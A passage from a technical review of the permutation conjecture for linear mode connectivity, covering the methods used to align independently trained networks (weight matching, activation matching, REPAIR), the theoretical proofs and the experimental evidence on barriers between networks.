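3. For most pairs of independently trained networks, some permutation removes the barrier.
4. The apparent basins are therefore largely copies of one basin.

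The argument depends almost entirely on whether a suitable permutation exists for most pairs of solutions, which the first two steps make plausible but don't imply. Even if all the basins are copies of one basin, the solutions in them could still compute different functions. In their conference slides, Entezari and colleagues want "functionally diverse solutions" in one basin, because averaging them could then replace an ensemble. Their paper also raises the possibility that all basins are "basically the same function", which is a much stronger claim.

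### Trained networks and shuffled copies

Trying every permutation is feasible only for tiny networks, since a single hidden layer of 16 neurons already has about 2 × 10¹³ orderings. Entezari and colleagues therefore tested the conjecture indirectly, by comparing networks trained from different random initialisations with random reorderings of one trained network. The reordered networks satisfy the conjecture by construction, because undoing the reordering removes the barrier. Entezari and colleagues argue that if the barriers in the two sets behave alike, the conjecture probably holds for the separately trained networks too.

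They trained more than 3,000 networks on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows some of the barriers between independently trained networks. The paper calls them loss barriers, but the values look like training error rates, since 0.90 and 0.99 are the error rates for random guessing among ten and a hundred classes.

| Network | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
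| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden layer, 1,024 neurons | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Two convolutional layers, 1,024 channels | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| VGG-16 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

As the one-layer network was widened from 8 to 32,768 neurons, the barrier rose and then fell, peaking at about the width needed to fit the training data. Adding layers raised the barrier quickly. The shuffled copies gave nearly the same curves for width and depth on all four datasets.

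They then repeated the comparison after searching for good permutations with simulated annealing. This method swaps randomly chosen neurons and keeps the swaps that lower the training error of the averaged network. Early on, it also accepts some swaps that raise the error, so it doesn't get stuck. For digit classifiers with one hidden layer, the search removed the barrier at every width. Where barriers remained, they were again similar in the two sets. For VGG and ResNet, the search did not reduce the barrier in either set.

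The results for these deep networks are very weak evidence. Their averaged networks do little better than guessing, as the average of two unrelated networks probably would. The failed search is no more informative. A perfect permutation certainly exists for the shuffled copies, so failing to find it shows only that simulated annealing is too weak for networks this deep.

The agreement for shallow networks is more interesting, but Ainsworth and colleagues point out another explanation for it. Solutions could fall into many families, each made up of one network and its reorderings, with barriers between the families that no permutation removes. A random ordering pairs unrelated neurons whether or not the two networks have learned the same function, so the barriers before any search could look alike in either case. The two explanations differ only in the barrier that remains after the best reordering,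 and simulated annealing gets close to that barrier only for some small, shallow networks.

### Networks so wide that order stops mattering

Reordered copies of a network are not always separated by a barrier either. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* averaged independently trained networks without aligning them. For VGG-11 at 16 times its usual width, the averaged network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 1.3 percentage points below that of the original networks. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, it was 2.7 points below. The averaged network's accuracy stayed high even when the neurons were shuffled at random before averaging.

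The explanation lies in the low rank of the trained weight matrices, which means that they respond strongly to only a few directions in their input. In very wide networks, each network's weights hardly respond to the other's signals. The averaged network therefore contains both networks side by side, with weaker signals. If f_A and f_B are the outputs of the two networks at layer ℓ, the averaged network's output there is approximately

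(½)^ℓ (f_A + f_B)

At the last layer, this is the output of an ensemble, scaled down. As with the shrunken networks in Garipov and colleagues' example, accuracy is preserved but the loss rises. The loss barrier approaches zero only after one scales the scores back up. The effect also disappears when weaker weight decay lets the rank of the matrices rise. That may be one reason Entezari and colleagues, who used no weight decay and much narrower networks, saw no such improvement for VGG and ResNet.

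At these widths, the conjecture holds for the rescaled loss even if the neurons in every network keep their original order. But the argument from neuron order no longer supports the conjecture, because there is almost no barrier left to attribute to neuron order.

### Proofs that a suitable permutation exists

Entezari and colleagues prove a version of their conjecture for untrained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random weights. Their proof divides the space of possible incoming weights into small cells. If the layer is wide enough, two random networks have nearly the same number of neurons in each cell, so almost every neuron in one has a close partner in the other. Moving a neuron to its partner's position then barely changes what it computes. For h hidden neurons and d inputs, the output of the interpolated network differs from the matching mixture of the two original outputs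 by at most about

h^(−1/(2d+4))

For digit images with 784 inputs, halving this bound takes 2¹⁵⁷² times as many neurons. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens during training.

Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, extend the result to trained networks with one hidden layer. They train two networks for the same time, starting from the same distribution of initial weights. If the layer is very wide and the SGD steps are very small, the neurons evolve almost independently, and each behaves like a random draw from a distribution that changes during training but is the same for both networks. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least movement, gives the best way to pair the neurons and shows that paired neurons get closer as the layer gets wider. With high probability,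 some permutation therefore makes the barrier as small as one likes.

The theorem proves the conjecture for solutions found by SGD, but only in a restricted setting. It assumes a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU, although the paper describes a way to relax this. The two networks also compute nearly the same function, because both average over many draws from the same distribution. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how a permutation could connect networks that have learned different functions.

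For deeper networks, Ferbach and colleagues have to assume that the neurons in each layer are independent draws. This is true at initialisation, but they don't show that it stays true during training. Even with this assumption, the required width grows rapidly with depth. For an error tolerance of ε, a layer needs roughly (1/ε)^m neurons, where m is the width required of the previous layer. With five inputs and a tolerance of one half, and ignoring constants, the first layer needs 2⁵ = 32 neurons and the second needs 2³², more than four billion.

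A matching lower bound shows that this growth is unavoidable if the proof must pair random neurons that give nearly the same output. The loss along the line could still be low for some other reason. The requirement is much milder if the weights lie close to a low-dimensional space. In digit classifiers with three hidden layers, Ferbach and colleagues found that barriers after matching tended to be higher when this approximate dimension was higher, though the pattern was less clear at the largest learning rate.

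### One function with its neurons divided differently

Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, obtain a much faster rate by studying a task whose solutions they can describe exactly. A fixed "teacher" network with M ReLU neurons supplies the targets, and a "student" network with m neurons is trained to match them. The teacher's neurons respond to perpendicular directions, and all output weights are 1. The student has zero loss exactly when each of its neurons points in one of the teacher's directions (or is zero) and the lengths in each direction add up to 1.

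If m = M, every perfect student is a reordering of the teacher, so the right permutation removes the barrier completely. A spare neuron changes this. Suppose the teacher computes relu(x₁) + relu(x₂), and two students with three neurons have these incoming weights:

| Neuron | Student A | Student B | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (½, 0) | (1, 0) | (¾, 0) |
| 2 | (½, 0) | (0, ½) | (¼, ¼) |
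| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, ½) | (0, ¾) |

Both students compute the teacher's function, but A uses two neurons for x₁ and B uses two for x₂. Every reordering therefore pairs at least one x₁ neuron with an x₂ neuron, so no permutation removes the barrier. The barrier is small. In the ordering shown, the midpoint's output is too low by ¼ min(|x₁|, |x₂|) whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs.

Zhan and colleagues assume that training assigns the spare neurons to the teacher's directions at random. As the student's width m grows, the barrier after the best permutation falls until m = M, rises to a peak at m = 2M, and then falls towards zero, a pattern they call double descent. The final fall occurs because random differences in how many neurons are assigned to each direction matter less in a wide student. The barrier is then at most of order m^(−1/2), whatever the number of inputs.

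They offer this as an explanation for the peak that Entezari and colleagues observed, but the match is imperfect. The observed peak came at about the width where networks first fit their training data, whereas in the teacher-student model the barrier vanishes at that width, m = M.

The fast rate also depends on the task being simple. Every perfect student here computes the same function, which need not be true with a finite training set, so the only difference left to reconcile is how the students divide their neurons among the teacher's directions.

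### Two networks that no permutation connects

The conjecture is restricted to solutions that SGD reaches, and Ainsworth and colleagues show why it has to be. Their example classifies points in a square, with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. A point is positive if x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Two networks, each with two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons, solve the task perfectly:

| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output |
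| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 1 − x₁ and relu(−x₂) | relu(x₁) and relu(−x₂) | −relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂) |
| Network B | relu(x₁) and 1 + x₂ | relu(x₁) and relu(−x₂) | −relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂) |

Both networks predict "positive" when the output is at least zero. Each of B's two hidden layers can be ordered in two ways, which gives four orderings of B. For two of them, the network halfway between A and the reordered B outputs −1 everywhere and misses every positive point. For the other two, it predicts "positive" whenever x₁ ≤ x₂. In all four cases, it misclassifies a quarter of the square.

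A and B give the same output at every point of the square, so a difference in function can't explain the barrier. A tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, while B does the reverse. Reordering neurons within a layer can't move a test from one layer to another.

The example doesn't contradict the conjecture, since Ainsworth and colleagues chose the weights by hand. The networks are also very narrow, although they think the same construction would work inside larger ones. The rescaled solutions of Zhao and colleagues have arbitrarily high barriers, which also shows that permutations can't connect all low-loss points. If permutations do connect trained networks, this is partly because training tends to find certain solutions, and the architecture alone doesn't guarantee it.

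### Different optimisers, different solutions

If connectivity depends on training, it may also depend on the optimiser. Ainsworth and colleagues report that their methods fail for digit classifiers trained with SGD when the learning rate is too low, or with Adam when it is too high. Ferbach and colleagues also got less clear results with Adam and left them out of their paper.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compare AdamW, a standard optimiser for large models, with the newer Muon. Both use weight decay, but it limits the weights differently in each. If AdamW converges with weight decay λ, no single weight exceeds 1/λ in size. Muon instead keeps each weight matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input, at or below 1/λ.

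Zhang and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the zero-loss solutions within either limit form a connected set. The AdamW set and the Muon set may overlap or be separate, depending on the data and the weight decay. Zhang and colleagues also construct a narrow network for which the two optimisers reach separate pieces of the zero-loss set, so every path between the two solutions crosses a barrier. In experiments with the language model GPT-2, however, they find low-loss paths both between networks trained with the same optimiser and between an AdamW network and a Muon network. Along the paths from AdamW to Muon networks, the singular values change gradually from one optimiser's typical pattern to the other's.

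These are curved paths, and the straight lines between the GPT-2 networks had a substantial barrier before any reordering, so the study doesn't test the conjecture directly. But it suggests that the conjecture may be hard to extend to several optimisers at once. Reordering the rows and columns of a matrix doesn't change its singular values, so no permutation can give an AdamW network the singular values of a Muon network, although a straight line of low loss might still join them.

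### What would count against the conjecture

A failed search for a permutation can't refute the conjecture, because it may have missed one that works. Ainsworth and colleagues put the number of orderings at about 10³⁵¹⁶⁰ for VGG-16 and consider the conjecture "essentially impossible to disprove" for networks of realistic width. As they note, they could not connect networks in the early stages of training, but Benzing and colleagues showed in 2022 that even untrained networks can be connected, using a permutation found at the end of training.

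The conjecture also does not specify the width h above which it should hold. Even a proof that no permutation connects most pairs of ordinary ResNet-20s would show only that h is larger than their width. To refute the conjecture, one would have to show that the barrier after the best permutation stays above some positive level for most pairs of SGD solutions, however wide the networks get.

Experiments could still make the conjecture less plausible. If the barrier stopped falling as networks got wider, this would be evidence against it, provided that the search was known to be reliable at those widths. One way to check the search is to have it match a network to a copy whose neurons have been shuffled. In a handful of these tests, the fastest method of Ainsworth and colleagues recovered the permutation exactly, whereas simulated annealing failed the same test on deep networks. But this is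 easier than matching two networks that have learned different weights. A harder check would start from two networks forked late in training, which differ but have no barrier between them, and shuffle the neurons of one. Undoing the shuffle would remove any barrier it created, so a barrier left after the search would mean that the search had missed a good permutation.

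## Aligning two networks and measuring what remains

A realistic network has too many neuron orderings to try them all, and simulated annealing takes days and still fails on deep networks. Ainsworth and colleagues introduced three better search methods. One pairs neurons with similar outputs and another pairs neurons with similar weights, and neither uses the barrier during the search.

### Matching activations

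Activation matching runs the same examples through both networks and records each neuron's activations, meaning its outputs. In each hidden layer, it then pairs neurons across the two networks to minimize the total squared distance between the activations of paired neurons. This pairing also has the largest total overlap, where the overlap of two neurons is the product of their activations on each example, summed over all examples.

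Suppose two networks have two hidden neurons each, and two examples produce these activations:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | (2, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Network B | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |

If B's neurons keep their order, the total overlap is 8 + 0 = 8 and the total squared distance is 0 + 18 = 18. If they are swapped, the overlap is 6 + 6 = 12 and the squared distance is 5 + 5 = 10. The method therefore swaps them, even though neuron 1 behaves identically in both networks. Keeping that pair would also match the remaining two neurons, whose overlap is 0.

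Pairing the units in a layer of one network with those in the same layer of the other is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Standard algorithms solve it exactly and quickly, even for a layer of 512 units, which has 512! possible pairings. Each layer of a plain network is a separate problem.

### Matching weights

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering of B that brings its parameters closest to A's, which means maximising

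⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨W_Lᴬ, W_LᴮP_{L−1}ᵀ⟩

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies the matching entries of two matrices and adds up the results. Each permutation appears in two terms, because reordering a layer moves both its incoming and its outgoing weights. The best order for one layer therefore depends on the order chosen for its neighbours. With a single hidden layer, this is still a linear assignment problem. With two or more, Ainsworth and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can solve it in general unless P = NP.

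They approximate the solution one layer at a time:

1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
2. Pick a layer, hold the order of all the others fixed, and solve the assignment problem for that layer exactly.
3. Go through all the layers in random order, and repeat until nothing changes.

Every change increases the total and the number of orderings is finite, so the procedure must stop. It can stop at an ordering that is far from the best but that no single-layer change improves. In practice, it takes 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet-50.

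The search should go over the layers more than once, because the best matching for a layer depends on its outgoing weights as well as its incoming ones. For example, suppose two linear networks, A and B, each have two hidden layers of two neurons and compute almost exactly f(x) = x. Their first-layer weights are the same, but A passes the signal on through its first neuron and B through its second. Matching the first layer on its incoming weights alone keeps the neurons in their original order, and the averaged network then outputs only about x/2. Matching on the outgoing weights as well swaps the neurons, and the average computes x almost exactly. On ImageNet, the average of two matched ResNet-50s reached 51% accuracy when the search ran until nothing changed, but only about 7% when it stopped after one pass.

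### Learning the permutation

The third method minimises the loss of the averaged network directly. A permutation can't change by a small amount, so there is no gradient to follow. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator. They keep an adjustable set of weights alongside B. At each step they find the reordering of B closest to those weights, average it with A, and compute the loss. They then apply the gradient to the adjustable weights as if the reordering step had not happened. The adjustable weights start out equal to A's, so the first reordering is the one that weight matching finds.

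This method gave the lowest barriers but was by far the most expensive. The other two came surprisingly close to it.

### Where matching removes the barrier

For digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, all three methods removed the barrier. After weight matching or the straight-through method, the test loss along the line became convex, and the merged network had a lower loss than either original.

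On CIFAR-10, weight matching left a clear barrier between networks of ordinary width, for both VGG-16 and ResNet-20. The barrier shrank as the networks got wider and reached zero for very wide ResNet-20s, the first such result for independently trained ResNets. On ImageNet, matching one pair of ordinary ResNet-50s reduced the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that matching would reduce it further in wider networks.

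Their methods also failed on networks early in training, on VGG networks trained on handwritten digits, and on ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose design gives it few permutation symmetries. The VGG failure is odd because handwritten digits are much easier to classify than CIFAR-10, where the methods matched VGG networks with some success.

### Merging networks trained on different data

Ainsworth and colleagues also tested whether matching can combine what two networks learned from different data. They split CIFAR-100 into two sets. The first had 80% of the images from the first fifty classes and 20% of those from the other fifty, and the second had the rest. They trained a ResNet-20 on each set and merged the two networks with weight matching. On the full test set, the best merged network had a lower loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy. An ensemble of the two networks did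 better, as did a single network trained on all the data.

In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues repeated the experiment with more standard ResNets and a correction described below. The best test loss fell from 1.73 to 1.30, and accuracy now improved as well. Each network over-predicts the classes it saw most often, so they also tried the much simpler step of scaling down its scores for those classes until its predictions were balanced. After this rescaling, either network alone beat the best merged network. The gain from merging is therefore weak evidence that the merged network combines the knowledge of both, since much of the gain could come from cancelling their opposite biases.

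### Averaged neurons lose variance

Even well-matched neurons are rarely identical. Jordan and colleagues found that the activations of paired neurons typically have a correlation of only about 0.4. Let X₁ and X₂ be the signals arriving at two paired neurons, each with variance v, and let ρ be their correlation. In the first layer of the averaged network, the matching neuron receives (X₁ + X₂)/2, whose variance is

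¼[Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + 2Cov(X₁, X₂)] = ¼(2v + 2ρv) = ½(1 + ρ)v

With ρ = 0.4, this is 0.7v, so the neuron loses 30% of its variance. Only perfectly correlated neurons keep all their variance. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the losses tend to compound with depth. In averaged VGG and ResNet-50 networks, the variance in the final layers was less than a tenth of its original value. In a 35-layer digit classifier, the activations in the last layers were almost the same for every input. Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse.

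Their remedy, also called REPAIR, rescales and shifts the signal at each neuron or channel of the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two original networks. In the example, the signal has to grow by a factor of 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. For deeper layers, they measure the correction by running about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the network halfway between two matched networks.

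| Network | Data | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet-20, 8 times usual width, batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 94.4 |
| ResNet-20, 8 times usual width, layer normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | below 1 | 56.5 |
| ResNet-50, double width | ImageNet | below 1 | 64.2 |

For the ordinary ResNet-50, the barrier in test error fell by 74%, from 76 to 20 percentage points. For ResNet-18, the paper reports a 90% reduction, to 1.5 points. The 90% seems to be relative to the 16-point barrier that Singh and Jaggi reached in 2020 with a different matching method. Compared with the same network before rescaling, the reduction is about 95%.

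The two ResNet-20 rows help explain Ainsworth and colleagues' success. Their CIFAR-10 networks used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals anew for each input and so may stop the losses from compounding. Batch normalisation is more common in ResNets, but after training it uses stored means and variances, which do not fit the averaged network. The zero barrier for wide ResNets therefore depended on an unusual design choice as well as on the permutation. When Jordan and colleagues reran the experiment with networks 32 times the usual width, they also got a higher barrier than Ainsworth and colleagues had reported.

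*Vanishing Feature* (2024) reports that a performance gap often remains after rescaling when the two networks started from different initialisations. In linear networks, the paper attributes variance collapse to the fading of the part of each activation that depends on the input, while the constant part from the biases does not fade.

### Rescaled networks lie off the straight line

For a network without normalisation layers, a good rescaled midpoint does not directly support the conjecture about straight lines, because rescaling changes the weights and so gives a different point in parameter space. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that this is no longer strict linear interpolation. The rescaled networks form a continuous curve from one network to the other, since the correction vanishes at both ends of the line and varies smoothly in between. Garipov and colleagues had to train a full set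 of parameters to get a low-loss curve, whereas this one needs only a scale and a shift for each channel, and the data determine both.

With batch normalisation, the corrected network is still on the straight line between the two networks if the stored means and variances don't count as parameters. Training measures these statistics from data rather than adjusting them by gradient descent, and recomputing them at every point leaves the trained weights exactly on the line. For ResNet-50, this smaller correction raises the midpoint accuracy to 53.2%, close to the 56.5% in the table. Ainsworth and colleagues also recomputed these statistics on ImageNet, so their 67% reduction includes that effect.

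Good performance at a rescaled midpoint also doesn't prove that the matching was good. *Harmony in Diversity* (2024) averaged VGG-11 networks at eight times their usual width without aligning them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was no better than guessing, but rescaling alone lifted it above 70%. The fair comparison for a matched and rescaled network is therefore an unmatched network with the same rescaling. Jordan and colleagues made this comparison and found that good performance near the midpoint required both matching and rescaling. However, *Do We Really Need Permutations?* found that matching makes almost no difference at very large widths.

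### Averaging weights and averaging activations

When matching does work, the averaged network seems to do something simple inside. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, compared its activations with those of the two original networks. In almost every layer, averaging the weights gave nearly the same activations as averaging the activations, apart from a scaling factor. They call this layerwise linear feature connectivity:

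c · h(αθ_A + (1−α)θ_B) = αh(θ_A) + (1−α)h(θ_B)

Here h(θ) is the list of activations in a layer and c is a positive number. This property held in every case of linear mode connectivity examined, both for copies forked from one run and for independently trained networks after matching. The two original networks had clearly different activations, so the result isn't trivial.

If the property holds at the output layer, linear mode connectivity follows for the error rate. Whenever both networks give the correct class the highest score, so does any weighted average of their scores. The averaged network is therefore wrong only on inputs that at least one of the originals gets wrong. If each original has an error rate of at most ε, the averaged network's error rate is at most 2ε.

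To see when the property arises, suppose a layer with averaged weights receives averaged activations. With W for the weights and H for the incoming activations, the layer computes

½(W_A + W_B) · ½(H_A + H_B) = ½(W_A H_A + W_B H_B) − ¼(W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B)

The first term on the right is the average of what the two original layers compute, and the second is an error. Zhou and colleagues found that the error is very small in linearly connected networks, even though W_A − W_B and H_A − H_B are both large. The activation function must also preserve the average. ReLU does so whenever the two signals have the same sign, which they found to be approximately true. If both conditions hold exactly, so does the property, with c = 1.

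The formula also gives a reason why matching helps, since weight matching is designed to shrink W_A − W_B and activation matching is designed to shrink H_A − H_B. If averaging the weights exactly averaged the activations, each layer would lose only the variance lost by averaging its own pairs of neurons, and variance collapse would not compound across layers. Compounding losses are therefore a sign that the property fails, or holds only with a c that grows from layer to layer.

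### What weight matching aligns

Weight matching brings networks only slightly closer together. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) measured the distance between networks before and after matching, and the loss barrier at the midpoint, in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*. A negative barrier means that the average has a lower loss than the originals. The last two columns are for a version of the straight-through method.

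| Network and data | Distance before | Distance, weight matching | Barrier, weight matching | Distance, straight-through | Barrier, straight-through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 0.035 | 799.8 | 0.060 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 0.167 | 711.1 | 0.119 |
| Plain network, clothing images | 121.9 | 100.0 | −0.183 | 118.3 | −0.342 |
| Plain network, digits | 81.2 | 64.8 | −0.033 | 74.0 | −0.037 |

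Weight matching reduced the distance by only about 7% for the two CIFAR-10 networks and by 18% to 20% for the others. The matched networks are still too far apart for a second-order approximation like that of Singh and colleagues to be accurate. For VGG-11, it gives a barrier of 2.96, about 85 times the measured value.

Ito and colleagues explain the low barriers in terms of the singular vectors of the weight matrices, the directions in which each matrix stretches its input. Independently trained networks have nearly the same singular values but different singular vectors, and weight matching mainly aligns the vectors with large singular values. The inputs to hidden layers lie mostly along these vectors, so these vectors largely determine what a layer computes.

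A reordering can make two layers behave almost identically on typical inputs while barely reducing the distance between their weights. Suppose two unrelated 100 × 100 weight matrices each have one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 3. Their squared distance is 2 × (10² + 99 × 3²) = 1,982. If a reordering perfectly aligned the top direction and left the rest unrelated, the squared distance would fall by 200, to 1,782, and the distance by about 5%. But the two layers would give the same output for inputs along the top direction. Although W_A − W_B in the previous formula's error term would still be large, it would have almost no effect on the activations that occur in practice.

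In real networks (VGG-11 and ResNet-20), the alignment reached only about 0.2 on a scale where 1 means the directions match completely, even for directions with large singular values. Activation matching gave similar results.

The straight-through method, by contrast, barely changed the distance between the CIFAR-10 networks and left their top directions almost unaligned, at 0.04 or less on the same scale, yet its barriers were about as low. Very different permutations can therefore lower the barrier between the same two networks, so a low barrier doesn't establish that the paired neurons have the same function. The difference matters more when aligning three or more networks.

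### Poor searches and unmatched neurons

A barrier may remain after matching because the search missed a better permutation, or because the networks differ in ways no permutation can remove. Ainsworth and colleagues do not rule out either explanation for networks of ordinary width.

There is good evidence that searches fail to find the best permutation. The jump from 7% to 51% on ImageNet came entirely from searching longer. Crisostomi found that the accuracy of the merged network can vary by up to 10% with the random seed used for weight matching. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) warns against strong conclusions about whether the permutation found is the best one. However, Crisostomi's own method removes this variation by updating all layers at once, and its merged networks are only about as good as those from weight matching. That is some evidence that better optimisation of the same objective won't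 eliminate the remaining barriers.

A search that changes nothing is especially hard to interpret. Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching to slightly perturbed copies of two kinds of transformer, and it returned the original order. Since the copies started out identical, this order may well be the right one, in which case the barrier has another cause. But the search also starts from that order and could have got stuck there.

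The weak correlation between paired neurons is better evidence for real differences. Jordan and colleagues matched neurons by correlation, which is a linear assignment problem, so their algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total correlation in a layer. If that pairing still gives correlations of about 0.4, no reordering of the layer's neurons will raise the average. In the first layer of two ResNet-50s, some paired filters looked almost identical, while others had no close match. This shows that the networks contain different neurons, but it does not show that a barrier between them is unavoidable, since the straight-through method finds low barriers without aligning the top directions.

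Some of the remaining barrier may come from symmetries other than permutation. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) matched two small language models trained from different seeds. Permutations reduced the barrier from 1.68 to 0.66, and adding sign flips reduced it to 0.42. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that the activations of trained networks may be related by more general linear maps, which become permutations only in the limit of infinite width. A neuron in one network would then correspond to a mixture of several neurons in the other. Singh and Jaggi's method allowed such mixtures and still left a barrier of 16 points for ResNet-18, but it didn't correct for the lost variance.

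## From pairs of networks to a whole set

Most matching experiments so far compare two networks at a time. Even if every pair has a suitable permutation, these permutations may conflict when three or more networks are aligned together. Sharma and colleagues therefore distinguish three claims about connectivity after permutation.

### Three claims about reordering

Write P[B] for network B after the permutation P has reordered its neurons. For a given set of networks or training runs, the claims are:

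- Weak connectivity: for any two networks A and B, there is a permutation P_AB such that A and P_AB[B] are linearly connected.
- Strong connectivity: each network A has a single permutation P_A, and P_A[A] and P_B[B] are linearly connected for every pair.
- Simultaneous weak connectivity: for any two training runs, there is a single permutation P such that A_t and P[B_t], the two networks after t steps, are linearly connected at every t.

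With ten networks, weak connectivity allows 45 separately chosen permutations, one for each pair. Strong connectivity allows only ten, one for each network.

Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity. If the line between P_A[A] and P_B[B] has no barrier, neither does the line between A and P_A⁻¹P_B[B], because applying P_A⁻¹ to both endpoints doesn't change the barrier. So P_AB = P_A⁻¹P_B is a suitable permutation for the pair.

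The converse fails. Suppose three networks, A, B and C, have two hidden neurons each. A and B are connected only in their original order, as are B and C, while A and C are connected only if one of them has its neurons swapped. Every pair has a suitable permutation, so weak connectivity holds. But if A keeps its order, B must keep its order to connect to A, and C must keep its order to connect to B, which leaves a barrier between A and C.

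Pairing neurons by the direction of their incoming weights can cause such a conflict. Suppose A's neurons point at 0° and 180°, B's at 60° and 240°, and C's at 120° and 300°. Pairing each neuron with the nearest one in the next network leads from A's neuron at 0° to B's at 60°, then to C's at 120°, and finally to A's at 180° instead of back to the one at 0°.

A single convex basin requires strong connectivity, because each network must have one position in the basin and the loss must stay low along the lines between all these positions. Averaging three or more networks also requires a single ordering of each network's neurons. But Sharma and colleagues note that strong connectivity isn't enough for convexity, because the loss can still be high in the region between these lines.

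### One permutation for two training runs

Sharma and colleagues tested simultaneous weak connectivity on pairs of VGG-16 networks with layer normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10 from different initialisations. They matched the neurons at the end of training and applied the resulting permutation to earlier checkpoints. Without the permutation, the error barrier between the trained networks was about 70%. With it, the barrier was 3–8% throughout training, still above Frankle and colleagues' 2% threshold.

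Matching the weights of the early checkpoints directly didn't work until about epoch 80 of 150. Early in training, weight matching found permutations that brought the weights closer together than the final permutation did, but left a higher barrier. So a good permutation already existed, but weight matching didn't find it.

When Sharma and colleagues forked each run after about epoch 5, the final permutation found for the two original runs also aligned the new copies. Copies forked from the same run at that stage were linearly connected to one another, so one permutation seems to align whole groups of connected solutions.

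They then pruned the networks by repeating these steps:

1. Train the network, then remove the 20% of weights with the smallest absolute values.
2. Reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training.
3. Train the smaller network again.

The permutation found for the two full networks also lowered the barriers between their pruned versions, and lowered them more than a permutation found by matching the pruned weights directly. After reordering B to match A, Sharma and colleagues removed from B the same weights that pruning had removed from A, reset the rest and retrained. The pruned B was as accurate as the full network for up to 12 rounds of pruning, which leave about 7% of the weights. Without the reordering, this transfer failed at every level of pruning.

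This is better evidence than a low barrier alone that matched neurons have similar roles, because the search used no information about pruning. But each permutation relates only two runs, so the experiments don't establish strong connectivity.

### Alignment through a third network

To test strong connectivity, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, aligned A and B separately with C, and measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. For both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, this barrier fell as the networks got wider but remained much higher than when they aligned A and B directly. They conjecture that strong connectivity holds for sufficiently wide networks.

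If all three barriers are low, strong connectivity holds for those three networks. A high barrier between A and B is harder to interpret, because several permutations may connect A to C and only some of them may also connect A to B. Direct and indirect alignment produced very different permutations, which did not become more similar as width increased.

*Mode Combinability* reports a more positive result from the same test: two ResNet-20s aligned with a third were linearly connected to each other. Width is a more likely explanation for the difference than architecture or matching method, since both studies used ResNet-20 with layer normalisation on CIFAR-10 and both tried weight matching. The networks in *Mode Combinability* were 32 times the usual width, and Sharma and colleagues found lower barriers in wider networks. *Mode Combinability* also counts high accuracy and low loss along the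 line as success, while Sharma and colleagues compare the barrier with the one left by direct alignment, which even a small barrier can exceed.

When very wide networks need no reordering, strong connectivity holds trivially, because every network can keep its original order. But this probably doesn't explain the result in *Mode Combinability*, which used a weight decay of 0.0001. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* found large barriers between unaligned networks at that weight decay, and low barriers at 0.003.

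Ito and colleagues ran the same test with weight matching and with a version of the straight-through method, and found that the choice of matching method also affects the result. The table compares the loss barriers at the midpoint after direct alignment and after alignment through a third network.

| Network and data | Weight matching, direct | Weight matching, through third | Straight-through, direct | Straight-through, through third |
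| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 0.141 | 0.060 | 2.172 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.167 | 0.294 | 0.119 | 1.693 |
| Plain network, clothing images | −0.183 | −0.174 | −0.342 | 0.023 |
| Plain network, digits | −0.033 | −0.031 | −0.037 | 0.017 |

The two methods do about equally well on pairs, but only weight matching carries over to the third line. For ResNet-20, accuracy at the midpoint dropped by 7 percentage points with weight matching and 34 with the straight-through method. Ito and colleagues explain that weight matching turns the leading singular vectors of both networks towards those of the third, and so towards each other. The straight-through method is only optimized for low loss between the two networks it is given, so its permutations needn't agree.

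For the plain networks, weight matching gave nearly the same loss barriers either way, which supports strong connectivity for those groups of three. The evidence is weaker for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, whose barriers rose. The VGG-11 figure is also very uncertain, since it is an average of three trials with a standard deviation as large as the average.

### The region between aligned networks

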